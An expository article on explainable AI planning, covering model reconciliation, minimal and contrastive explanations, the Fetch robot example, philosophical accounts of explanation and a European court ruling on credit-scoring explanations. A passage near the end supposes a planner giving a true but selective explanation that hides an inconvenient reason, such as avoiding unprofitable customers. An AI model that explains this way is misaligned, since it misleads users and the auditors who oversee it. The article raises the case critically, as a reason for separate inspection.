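# Minimal and contrastive explanations in AI planning

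## Planning models, plans and questions about plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will reach a goal, and in what order. A program that does this is called a planner. Researchers have applied planners to drilling, electricity networks, underwater vehicles and robots. A planner's output can be hard to follow even when it is right. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, describe a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, while the load is light, because high demand at the evening peak will leave the network without the flexibility to change its configuration. An operator who sees only the afternoon step could reasonably ask why it is there.

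Explainable planning studies how a planning system should answer questions about its plans. It emerged as a research area of its own in the late 2010s. Explaining plans has an advantage over explaining neural networks, because a planner works from a written description of the task that people can read without knowing how the planner works. The description covers what can happen in the world but not how to search for a solution. An explanation can present parts of this description, but how much it should include is an open question.

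### The planning model

In classical planning, the simplest form, every action has a known outcome and nothing changes unless an action changes it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the standard definition. There is a finite set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the arm is tucked" (the papers call them fluents). A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action *a* has a cost and three sets of facts: the preconditions pre(*a*), which must all be true before the action can happen; the add effects add(*a*), which the action makes true; and the delete effects del(*a*), which it makes false. If a state *s* contains all of pre(*a*), then carrying out *a* leads to the state

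*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. If a precondition is missing, the action is impossible in *s*. To complete the description one needs a starting state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. All of this together is the planning model.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which every goal fact is true. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less, so several plans can be optimal.

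Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, express plan validity and optimality in logic for the case where every action has the same cost. A plan of *n* steps is valid if the model allows at least one course of events in which the plan's actions happen and the goal holds at step *n*. It is optimal if the goal is also false at every step from 0 to *n* − 1 in every course of events that the model allows. A listener can check validity by following the plan step by step, but this does not establish optimality, which depends on all the alternatives. Vasileiou and colleagues add that a person has to accept that a plan is valid before its optimality can matter, and that some people will not care about optimality at all.

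### The Fetch robot and its two models

Fetch is a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down. In Chakraborti and colleagues' example, the robot must tuck its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The manufacturer, Fetch Robotics, prescribes the same posture on ramps to keep the centre of gravity as low as possible. This rule is not obvious from the robot's appearance. The task is to carry a block from location 1 to location 2. The robot and the block both start at location 1, and the robot's hand is empty.

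This task has two models. The robot's planner uses the planning model. The listener's model is what the person watching believes about the robot's task, written in the same form. Both models have the same starting state, goal, and actions of picking up and putting down, but they differ on moving and tucking.

| Action | Robot's planning model | Listener's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires the robot to be at the place it leaves, a tucked arm and a crouched torso | Requires only that the robot is at the place it leaves |
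| Tuck | Makes the arm tucked and the torso crouched | Makes the arm tucked |
| Crouch | Makes the torso crouched | Makes the torso crouched |

The robot's plan has four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. If every action has a cost of one, no plan in the robot's model has a lower total cost. The robot must pick up the block, move, and put it down to get it to location 2, and it can move only with its arm tucked, which requires the tuck action. The plan needs no separate action to lower the torso because tucking the arm also lowers it.

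The listener expects a plan of three actions: pick up, move, put down. In the listener's model, that plan reaches the goal at a cost of three. The robot's four-action plan also reaches the goal, but it includes an action that seems useless. So the listener has no reason to doubt that the robot's plan works, but cannot see why it is the best one available.

To compare models item by item, Chakraborti and colleagues break each of them into single statements, such as "move has the precondition hand-tucked" or "the starting state has hand-empty". A model is then a set of statements, and a model difference is a statement that belongs to one set and not the other. In the Fetch example there are three:

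- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a crouched torso;
- tucking the arm also crouches the torso.

The listener does not know any of these three things. A listener may also believe in a precondition or an effect that the planning model lacks, in which case the correction removes it from the listener's model.

Suppose the listener asks why the robot tucked its arm. The system could give the whole planning model. Even in this toy example, the starting state, the goal and the actions in the table take twelve statements in the robot's model, not counting picking up, putting down and the costs. The system could instead list all three model differences, or give only the knowledge needed to answer the question, which here can be a single correction.

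These outputs differ in length and in the information the system needs to produce them. Handing over the model requires no information about the listener. A list of differences requires the listener's model, and an answer that only settles the question also requires some information about what was asked. In practice, the system has at best an estimate of the listener's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner has this model in the right format, and acknowledge that a real system would have to learn it.

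### Listeners, facts and foils

The listener is the person who receives the explanation (papers say "explainee"). *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes the end user, who works with the plans or is affected by them; the domain designer, who writes the planning model; and the algorithm designer, who develops the planner. An algorithm designer looking for a bug may well want the steps of the search, but an end user normally does not. Most of the work on short explanations is meant for end users.

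A question about a plan has a fact, which is what the planner did, and often a foil, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that in planning the fact is very often the proposed plan and the foil is another plan that the user expected. In the Fetch example, the foil is the three-action plan.

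People often leave out the foil, so the same words can express two different questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. The question of why the Fetch robot tucked its arm is ambiguous in the same way. Someone may want to know why the robot did not drive off with its arm out, and the answer is that moving requires a tucked arm. Someone who already knows that moving requires a crouched torso may instead want to know why the robot did not crouch as well, and the answer is that tucking the arm also crouches the torso.

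In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues sort foils by how much of the alternative the questioner specifies. "Why not this other plan?" specifies all of it. "Why does the plan not contain action A?" specifies part of it, so every plan that contains A counts as a foil. "Why this plan?" specifies none of it, and they interpret the question as "as opposed to all other plans". They say an explanation must let the listener verify that the foil either fails to solve the problem or is no better than the planner's choice, and one that does so is sufficient. A tie between the two plans is therefore enough to defend the planner's choice.

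People may also disagree about which measure makes one plan better than another. One of six questions that Fox and colleagues want a planner to answer is why its plan is more efficient, safer or cheaper than the one the questioner would have chosen. If the planner was minimising time and the questioner cares about money, the answer may be that they were comparing plans on different scales. The other questions are why the planner did something, why it did not do something else, why it cannot do what the user asked, and, once a plan is under way, why it does or does not need to replan. The question about impossibility differs slightly from the rest because the fact is a failure to find any plan and the foil is success.

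Most of the questions people asked about plans in a study by Krarup and colleagues were contrastive. The researchers showed 15 participants videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions. They sorted 151 of these, about 90 per cent, into seven contrastive types. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan contains some action rather than leaving it out. Another 35 questions were about why the planner chose one action rather than another in a particular state, 17 were about an action that the plan omits, and the remaining 24 were about order and timing.

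The study behind the 90 per cent figure is good evidence that people ask about particular choices in a plan far more than about the system in general, but it is weaker evidence that they have a rival plan ready. Its significance test compares the words "why", "how" and "what", and does not test whether the questioner had an alternative in mind. A bare "why did it do A?" fits the most common type if it is read as "why did it do A rather than not do A?", and nearly any "why" question about an action can be read that way. Krarup and colleagues allow that a user may have no definite alternative plan. Their hypothesis also concerned people who know the planning model well, whereas the Fetch listener does not.

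### Two meanings of "minimal"

Papers use "minimal" in two senses. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines both for explanations of machine-learning predictions, and the definitions carry over to planning. A sufficient explanation is smallest (the paper's term is "cardinally-minimal") if no other sufficient explanation has fewer items. It is irreducible ("subset-minimal") if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

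Every smallest explanation is irreducible, but an irreducible explanation is not always the smallest. For example, a driver might ask why a navigation system avoided a bridge. "The bridge is closed" would be a sufficient answer. So would "the bridge charges a toll" together with "your settings exclude toll roads". This second answer is irreducible because neither part is sufficient alone, but it is not the smallest because the first answer has only one part. The Fetch example has the same kind of pair. There can also be several smallest explanations, and they can't be ranked by length.

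An explanation is irreducible if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Testing this by removing one item at a time is reliable only if adding a true item to a sufficient explanation never makes it insufficient. Corrections to a listener's model do not always meet this condition, because one more true fact can make a plan that had begun to look right look wrong again.

### The claim and the evidence for it

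Much of the work on explainable planning rests on the claim that a plan's explanation is the knowledge that answers the listener's question, not the whole planning model. Two criteria accompany this claim. Minimality requires an explanation to contain only what justifies the decision to this particular listener, and contrastiveness requires it to give the reason for this plan rather than another. Researchers often assume minimality without testing it. Bassan and colleagues call it a common assumption in their field that smaller explanations are more meaningful. Sreedharan and colleagues use length as a "first approximation" of an explanation's complexity. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of explaining plans to a user with a different model as giving that user the minimum number of model changes.

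Four kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Both criteria come from arguments among philosophers and psychologists about what people want to know when they ask why. Formal definitions make "sufficient" and "minimal" exact enough to check, and can reveal conflicts, for example between a short explanation and one that remains valid whatever the listener learns next. Measurements on test problems show how much shorter the minimal answers are than a full list of differences and how long a computer takes to find them. Only experiments in which people write, receive and judge explanations can show whether an explanation satisfies its listener, because one that is provably minimal and quick to compute can still leave the listener puzzled or wanting more.

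## The argument that a full model is not an explanation

A planning model contains the whole description of the task from which the planner worked, so it may seem odd to deny that the model explains the plan. The argument for denying it has four steps:

1. A person who asks for an explanation lacks some particular piece of knowledge.
2. Countless true facts contribute to any decision, and most of them are not the missing piece.
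3. A comparison with the alternative that the person had in mind removes the facts that both options share.
4. A person who receives the full model still has to find the relevant part and work out what follows from it, which is the work they wanted help with.

Planning researchers borrowed most of this argument from philosophy and psychology. Builders of expert systems had already encountered part of the problem.

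### Rule traces in expert systems

An expert system was a program that applied a specialist's if-then rules to a case. Researchers at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. When MYCIN prompted for information, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to print the rules that had led to it. These printouts are called rule traces.

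In the early 1980s, William Swartout worked on a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and he found that traces did not fully explain its advice. A trace could show that the program had lowered the dose because the patient's calcium was high, but not why high calcium calls for a lower dose. The reason is that high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. The programmers had relied on this knowledge when they wrote the program, but left it out because the program could run without it.

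Planning models have the same limitation. The Fetch robot's model includes the requirement that the torso be crouched when the robot moves, but not the reason, which is the risk of toppling. Someone could read the whole model without learning why the torso must be low. A full model can therefore leave out needed information as well as include too much, and selecting a small part of it solves only the second problem.

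### A gap in the listener's knowledge

Fox and colleagues describe a request for an explanation as an attempt to get knowledge that the questioner lacks and believes the system has. They conclude that restating the algorithm's steps in ordinary language is usually the wrong response. Many planners choose actions by using a simplified version of the task to estimate how far each one would leave them from the goal. The answer "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of almost any action in a sensible plan, so the questioner learns nothing from it.

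A questioner may be puzzled by an action without having a rival plan in mind. Fox and colleagues point out that, in a long plan, the questioner may simply have missed which later action depends on it. It is then enough to say that action A is there to make action B possible.

The missing knowledge can also lie outside the planning model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a planner may return no plan: none exists, or the planner has reached its limits and cannot determine whether one exists. In the second case, the user needs to know something about the planner, and no statement about the task will help.

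People sometimes ask for an explanation of something they already understand. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) gives the example of a teacher who asks for an explanation in an exam to find out what the student knows. Someone testing a planner is in a similar position. The first step of the argument is plausible for a puzzled user, but it does not cover everyone who might ask.

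### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give the idea of a gap a formal definition. They describe a situation with variables, and equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. A few variables take their values from outside the model, and one complete setting of these outside variables is a context. The listener does not know which context is the real one. Let *K* be the set of contexts that the listener considers possible, and suppose for now that the listener knows the equations. Then a set of facts, written *X* = *x*, explains an event φ relative to *K* if it meets four conditions:

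- **EX1.** φ is true in every context in *K*. The listener already accepts that the event happened.
- **EX2.** In every context in *K* where *X* = *x* is true, it is a sufficient cause of φ.
- **EX3.** *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** *X* = *x* is false in at least one context in *K* and true in at least one other. The listener does not know it yet, but has not ruled it out either.

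In the technical sense used here, *X* = *x* is roughly a "sufficient cause" of φ if both are true and φ would have been false had *X* had different values, possibly with some other variables fixed at chosen settings. A sufficient cause can include irrelevant details. In Halpern and Pearl's example, an arsonist drops a lit match and sneezes, and EX3 excludes the sneeze.

In a longer version of the example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and it takes both matches to burn the forest down. The listener knows that there was a fire, but thinks that lightning may have started it and that either arsonist may have dropped a match without the other. Naming only the first arsonist does not explain the fire, because in one of the contexts the listener considers possible, he dropped his match but lightning caused the fire, so EX2 fails. Naming both arsonists does explain it. If one match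 were enough, naming either arsonist would explain the fire. If the listener already knows that the two arsonists are the only possible cause, nothing is left to explain, because no fact satisfies EX4.

The same conditions keep known or unnecessary background facts out of an explanation. Every forest fire needs oxygen, but EX4 rules out "there was oxygen" as an explanation for a listener who already knows it. EX3 rules out adding oxygen to an explanation that works without it and, for the same reason, listing everything that contributed to the fire.

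A listener may also know the facts but not the rule that connects them. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about someone who asks why a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A person who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to hear that he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing, while a person who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer. The Fetch listener is closer to the second person, having seen the robot tuck its arm without knowing that it must do so to move. Halpern and Pearl allow for such cases by letting an explanation include parts of the causal model.

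Their definition shows that "only what this listener lacks" can be made precise. It does not show that people want such explanations, and Halpern and Pearl support it only with its intuitive appeal and its handling of examples. One example suggests that people often accept less. Victoria has a tan, and the listener is told that she took a holiday in the Canary Islands. Most people would be satisfied with that, but the listener can imagine that it was cloudy there and that Victoria got her tan at a salon, so the holiday alone fails EX2. The full explanation is that she went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that it really was the cause. If the listener thinks there was a 90 per cent chance of sun, its goodness is 0.9.

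The definition also does not include a foil. The listener's existing knowledge and the minimality condition are enough to shorten an explanation considerably, even without comparing the event with an alternative. Minimality and contrastiveness are therefore separate criteria, and each needs its own justification.

### What a contrast removes

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, defends contrastive explanation by pointing out that one cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. During a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to build up food reserves. Both are causes, but Lipton suggests that the two people are asking different questions. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why there is one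 in India rather than in other countries.

Lipton's difference condition, which he published in 1990, requires that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. He modeled it on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. Suppose that Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains this difference if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too.

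Miller uses a program that sorts pictures of arthropods to show how much shorter a contrastive explanation can be. A full explanation of why the program labelled a picture "beetle" would have to include the legs, eyes, wings and absence of a stinger. Explaining why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" requires only the fact that the animal has six legs, since spiders have eight. Someone who expected "fly" would instead need to hear about the number of eyes, because flies also have six legs.

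#### The objection that "rather than" only means "and not"

Dennis Temple objected in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means only "why P and not Q?" If he is right, the foil Q adds a second fact to be explained rather than narrowing the question, and the explainer must still give a full account of P.

Lipton takes this to mean that we first explain P and then observe that P prevented Q. This fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. It also fails when P and Q could not both happen. If Johnson won a race, Christie and Williams both lost it, so on Temple's view whatever explains Johnson's victory should explain equally well why he beat each of them. But suppose the race took place at high altitude, which suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie. The altitude explains why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams did.

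This defeats the two-stage procedure, but a defender of Temple could give it up and explain the two outcomes side by side, by saying that Smith had syphilis and Jones did not. Lipton would cite the same facts, and it is still disputed whether they are enough. Only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so these facts are not a full explanation of why Smith did. Lipton's condition does not require one, but several philosophers still hold that a contrastive explanation must include an explanation of P itself.

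The choice between the two readings matters less for plans than one might expect. On Temple's reading, the system would have to explain both why the robot's plan works and why the expected plan does not, but the listener in the Fetch example already accepts that the robot's plan works. The two readings require different explanations for a listener who doubts that it works.

#### What contrast leaves undecided

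Lipton also rejects David Lewis's proposal that the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained why he had visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by saying that Monash had invited him. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain his choice.

Lipton acknowledges that he does not define what makes one cause the counterpart of another. He also acknowledges that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, and that it fits poorly with questions such as why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. Explanations of plans often face this difficulty because the foil is a course of action that nobody took. A planner, unlike a historian, can partly remedy this by running the foil through the planning model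 and recording where it fails.

Lipton's condition also does not determine which difference to cite when there are several, as he says there nearly always are. In the Fetch example, the need for a tucked arm and the need for a crouched torso would each rule out the foil, but they are not equally good answers. A listener who hears only about the crouched torso, and does not know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, will conclude that the robot's own plan fails as well. Contrast narrows the choice to these two facts, but choosing between them requires knowledge of the listener.

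If the questioner has no definite foil, contrast does little to narrow the explanation. Miller reports Lipton's observation that explaining "why P rather than not P?" means giving all the causes of P. Guessing the foil is risky, as Willie Sutton's answer showed. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil. This seems reasonable for surprising decisions, since the questioner presumably expected something more ordinary.

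Most of the philosophers and psychologists whom Miller reviews think that every "why" question has a foil, even if nobody states it. He reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact because they are curious how it came about. On their view, a good answer to such a question follows an unbroken chain of causes, and giving only the difference between the fact and a foil would not answer it. An operator who wants to understand how a day's plan for an electricity network fits together may be asking that sort of question.

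### Saying as much as the listener needs

The psychologist Denis Hilton reached similar conclusions by treating explanation as conversation. In his 1990 account, as Miller summarises it, a person first works out why something happened and then tells someone else, to close a gap in the listener's knowledge. How good an explanation is therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, adds that explanations should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear.

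These four requirements come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow. His maxim of quantity, which bears on length, says that speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. Miller uses the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to show how such maxims affect explanations. A faulty seal is a better explanation of the explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, even if we are more certain about the oxygen, because a speaker can assume the listener already knows about the oxygen.

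People who argue for minimal explanations tend to rely on the second half of Grice's maxim, but an explanation that leaves the listener puzzled breaks the first half, however short it is. It is also unclear how closely people follow the second half. *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* reports experiments in which people described objects so that someone else could pick them out. Speakers gave more detail than necessary almost a third of the time, and listeners judged these descriptions no worse than concise ones. Describing an object is simpler than explaining a decision, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations, but a little extra information may do less harm than the maxim suggests.

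Miller's survey of more than 250 publications is the usual source for the claim that explanations are contrastive, selected and social. He calls them selected because people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event, and settle on one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number. He calls them social because they pass knowledge from one person to another and depend on what the explainer thinks the other person believes. He adds that citing a cause works better than citing a probability. For example, a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did.

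Miller's review is good evidence about how people explain everyday events to each other, but he extends it to machines by analogy. He supports the analogy with a suggestion by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people apply their ideas about human behaviour to artificial agents. Miller also describes the way people select causes as biased. People usually pick one or two causes, but this does not show that they pick the right ones or that a planner should imitate them.

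### How much work the listener has to do

Miller distinguishes finding the causes of an event from explaining it. He argues that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it only accomplishes the first. A person might construct an explanation from the display, but the display is not itself an explanation. He considers the objection that the chains in an AI model are much shorter than those in the real world, and so easier to understand. He responds that length is not the only problem, because people seem to think in contrasts regardless of the chain's length.

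Chakraborti and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier research on explaining plans. They say that in most of it, the planner justified its decisions in terms of its own model. They call this a "soliloquy" and consider it wholly inadequate when the listener's model differs from the planner's, unless the listener is an expert "debugger" who knows the system's inner workings. For everyone else, they propose model reconciliation, in which the system corrects the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it.

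Their soliloquy charge is more about whether an explanation fits its listener than about its length. "This plan has the lowest cost" is short and true, but the Fetch listener, who expects a lower-cost plan, would not believe it. A full list of model differences is much longer, but it addresses what this listener has wrong. The charge is therefore a reason to consider the listener's model, but not a reason to keep the explanation short. Chakraborti and colleagues give a separate reason for brevity, that larger explanations are harder for people to absorb. Their paper tests algorithms on planning problems and does not test this claim with people.

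A short explanation also requires the listener to reason. Someone who learns that moving requires a tucked arm still has to see that the three-action plan fails and that no other plan costs less than the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues assume the listener can do this, because they treat the listener as able to plan as well as the planner. If that were true, a listener with the whole planning model could also work out that the plan is optimal, and would not need anyone to select the relevant part. The case against handing over the model depends on limits that this assumption leaves out, such as the time it takes to read a large model and the difficulty of planning in one's head. Those limits matter a great deal for a model with thousands of statements and very little for a toy example with twelve, so the strength of the argument's fourth step depends on the size of the model.

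### Explaining a decision and inspecting a system

Whoever selects the reasons in an explanation can hide the others. An auditor may need the facts that an explanation for a customer leaves out. Suppose a delivery planner avoids a district both because a road there is closed and because customers there are unprofitable. If either reason is sufficient, the system could mention only the road and still give a true, minimal and contrastive explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's own model, which prevents the system from inventing reasons but still lets it leave out inconvenient ones.

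Miller's review gives this worry some support. He writes that if an explanation is meant to win the user's trust, persuading the user might matter more than conveying the true cause. He also distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows that a decision is good without necessarily showing how the system made it. Many explanations of plans are justifications in this sense, since they show that no alternative was better but do not mention the search that found the plan. They may satisfy a user but not an inspector looking for a fault in the search.

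The best response to the objection is that explaining a decision differs from disclosing a system for inspection. An explanation should let a particular person understand a decision and, if necessary, dispute it. Disclosure should let a competent inspector check the system, including parts nobody has asked about, and can be as long and technical as the inspection requires. The expert debugger in Chakraborti and colleagues' exception needs disclosure.

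European data protection law makes a similar separation. In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation gives a person subject to such a decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that means. An expert it had appointed thought CK should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account.

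The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. Giving her only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard, and neither does describing every step in detail. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex.

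The Court also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to a contrastive explanation, with the refusal as the fact and approval as the foil. It is narrower in that it describes changes to her data and need not explain why the company's rules are as they are. The Court presented it as one acceptable form of explanation.

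CK's case also shows why a person may need more than an explanation. A short, clear explanation can be false, and its recipient may have no way to find out. The information the company gave CK, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down for poor credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

The judgment provides another route for information that a company claims is a trade secret or that contains other people's personal data. The company must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This procedure settles disputes about access and is not a general audit, but the Regulation separately gives supervisory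 authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks.

The judgment concerns credit scores rather than plans, and because it interprets a legal right, it is not evidence about what people understand or prefer. It does show that a legal system can refuse to treat a disclosed algorithm as an explanation and still let an authority check what the explanation is based on. The equivalent for a planner would be to give the user a selected answer and the inspector the full planning model. Even the inspector might need more than the model. Someone who asks why the designers gave one road a higher cost than another wants the designers' reasons, which may never have gone into the model, as with Swartout's digitalis program.

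## Explaining by correcting the fewest of the listener's mistakes

In model reconciliation, a system selects an explanation that corrects only as many of the listener's mistakes as needed to make the plan look right. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives a fuller account.

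A planner can sometimes avoid explaining anything by choosing a plan that the listener already expects, even if that plan is less efficient. This does not help the Fetch robot, because its listener expects it to drive off with its arm out, which the planning model does not allow. Model reconciliation keeps the plan and changes what the listener believes.

### The model reconciliation problem

Let *R* be the planner's model and *H* the listener's model. C(π, *M*) is the cost of a plan π in a model *M*, and it is infinite if π does not reach the goal there. Best(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. A model reconciliation problem consists of *R*, *H* and a plan π that is optimal in *R*, so that C(π, *R*) = Best(*R*). An explanation is a set of corrections *E* that makes π optimal for the listener too:

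C(π, *H* + *E*) = Best(*H* + *E*),

where *H* + *E* is the listener's model after the corrections. In the Fetch example, the explanation has to close a gap of one between the robot's four-action plan and the three-action plan that the listener expects.

The 2017 paper used a weaker definition, under which any set of corrections that narrowed the gap counted as an explanation. Closing the gap completely was one of several desirable properties. The 2021 paper made optimality part of the definition.

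The statements into which Chakraborti and colleagues break each model are of six kinds. A statement can say that a fact is true at the start, that a fact belongs to the goal, or that an action has a certain precondition, add effect, delete effect or cost. If Γ(*M*) is the set of statements for model *M*, the model differences are

*D* = (Γ(*R*) \ Γ(*H*)) ∪ (Γ(*H*) \ Γ(*R*)),

and every explanation is a subset of *D*. Three differences allow 2³ = 8 subsets, and ten allow 1,024.

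The number of corrections depends partly on how the model is written, so an explanation has the fewest corrections only for a given notation. Correcting an action's cost takes two edits, one to remove the old value and one to add the new one. Correcting a rule about moving takes one edit if the model has a single general move action, but many if it has a separate action for each pair of locations. In the Fetch example, the printed corrections are written for a move between two particular locations, while in the experiments in the same papers, each correction is written for the action in general.

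### Four requirements

Both papers judge explanations by four requirements:

- Completeness: the plan is optimal in the listener's corrected model.
- Conciseness: the explanation contains few corrections.
- Monotonicity: the plan is optimal after the explanation and remains so whatever further true corrections the listener receives. Formally, it is optimal in *H* + *E*′ for every *E*′ that contains *E* and is contained in *D*.
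- Computability: the planner can find the explanation without too much work.

A monotonic explanation is always complete, because *E*′ can be *E* itself. The requirements can also conflict. For example, a list of every difference takes almost no work to produce but may be very hard for a person to absorb.

Completeness implies a contrast with every possible foil, so the listener doesn't have to name one. If the plan has the lowest cost in the corrected model, it costs no more than any alternative the listener could propose. But the explanation must also rule out alternatives the listener never considered, which can make it longer than a reply to one named alternative.

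The sources treat ties slightly differently. When the listener names an alternative, the 2021 paper requires the planner's plan to have a strictly lower cost, which even an optimal plan won't have if the two are tied. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues require only that the planner's plan be at least as good as the alternative.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that when a planner finds a better plan than the listener thought possible, showing that the plan works is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed and that there is a shortcut on the far bank. The driver expects a long detour, so the mistake about the shortcut does not matter yet. Once the driver learns that the bridge is open, the planner's route seems possible, but it looks worse than crossing the bridge and taking the shortcut.

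The demand for optimality is also debatable. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations generally need optimal plans, and notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete events with continuous change. No algorithm can solve that problem in every case, so a test that depends on it will not always be available. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes a more flexible framework in which the two models must agree on some chosen property of the decision, which in the original work was optimality. The 2021 paper also suggests accepting a plan whose cost is within a set margin of the optimal cost, to allow for listeners who do not plan perfectly.

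### Four types of explanation

A plan patch explanation gives the listener every difference between the two models that concerns an action in the plan. The planner can find these differences by comparing the models directly, without searching. However, the explanation may include differences the listener did not need to know, and it leaves out mistakes about actions that the plan does not use. For example, if a driver wrongly believes that a side road is open and the planner's route avoids it, the explanation will not correct that belief, and the driver will still think the side road is the better way.

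A full-difference explanation (called a model patch explanation, or MPE, in the papers) gives the listener everything in *D*. It makes the listener's model identical to the planner's, so it is always complete and monotonic, but it can be very long.

The other two types try to keep the guarantees with shorter explanations. A minimally complete explanation (MCE) has the fewest corrections of any complete explanation, and a minimally monotonic explanation (MME) has the fewest of any monotonic explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues rate the four types as follows, with question marks for the computability of the last two.

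| Explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full-difference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete (MCE) | Yes | Yes | No | ? |
| Minimally monotonic (MME) | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

"No" means that the type of explanation does not guarantee the property, although a particular explanation may have it. Plan patch explanations are marked "Yes" for conciseness, but they are not always shorter than an explanation that lists every difference. In the Fetch example, all three differences concern moving or tucking, and the plan uses both actions, so the plan patch explanation lists all three.

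An MCE never has more corrections than an MME for the same problem, because every monotonic explanation is complete and no complete explanation has fewer corrections than an MCE. Both have the fewest corrections possible for their type, which is a stricter requirement than having no correction that can be removed. A problem may have several of each, for instance when different corrections support the same step of the plan.

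### The eight subsets in the Fetch example

The three differences in the Fetch example are the arm rule (moving requires a tucked arm), the torso rule (moving requires a crouched torso) and the tuck effect (tucking the arm also crouches the torso). The papers discuss only some of the eight possible subsets of these differences. The table below shows the results for all eight, worked out from the two models with each action costing one unit. The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block.

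| Corrections the listener has received | Cost of the cheapest plan | The robot's plan in this model | Complete | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Works, but costs 4 | No | No |
| Arm rule | 4 | Optimal | Yes | No |
| Torso rule | 4 | Fails: the torso is not crouched | No | No |
| Tuck effect | 3 | Works, but costs 4 | No | No |
| Arm rule, torso rule | 5 | Fails: the torso is not crouched | No | No |
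| Arm rule, tuck effect | 4 | Optimal | Yes | Yes |
| Torso rule, tuck effect | 4 | Optimal, tied with another plan | Yes | Yes |
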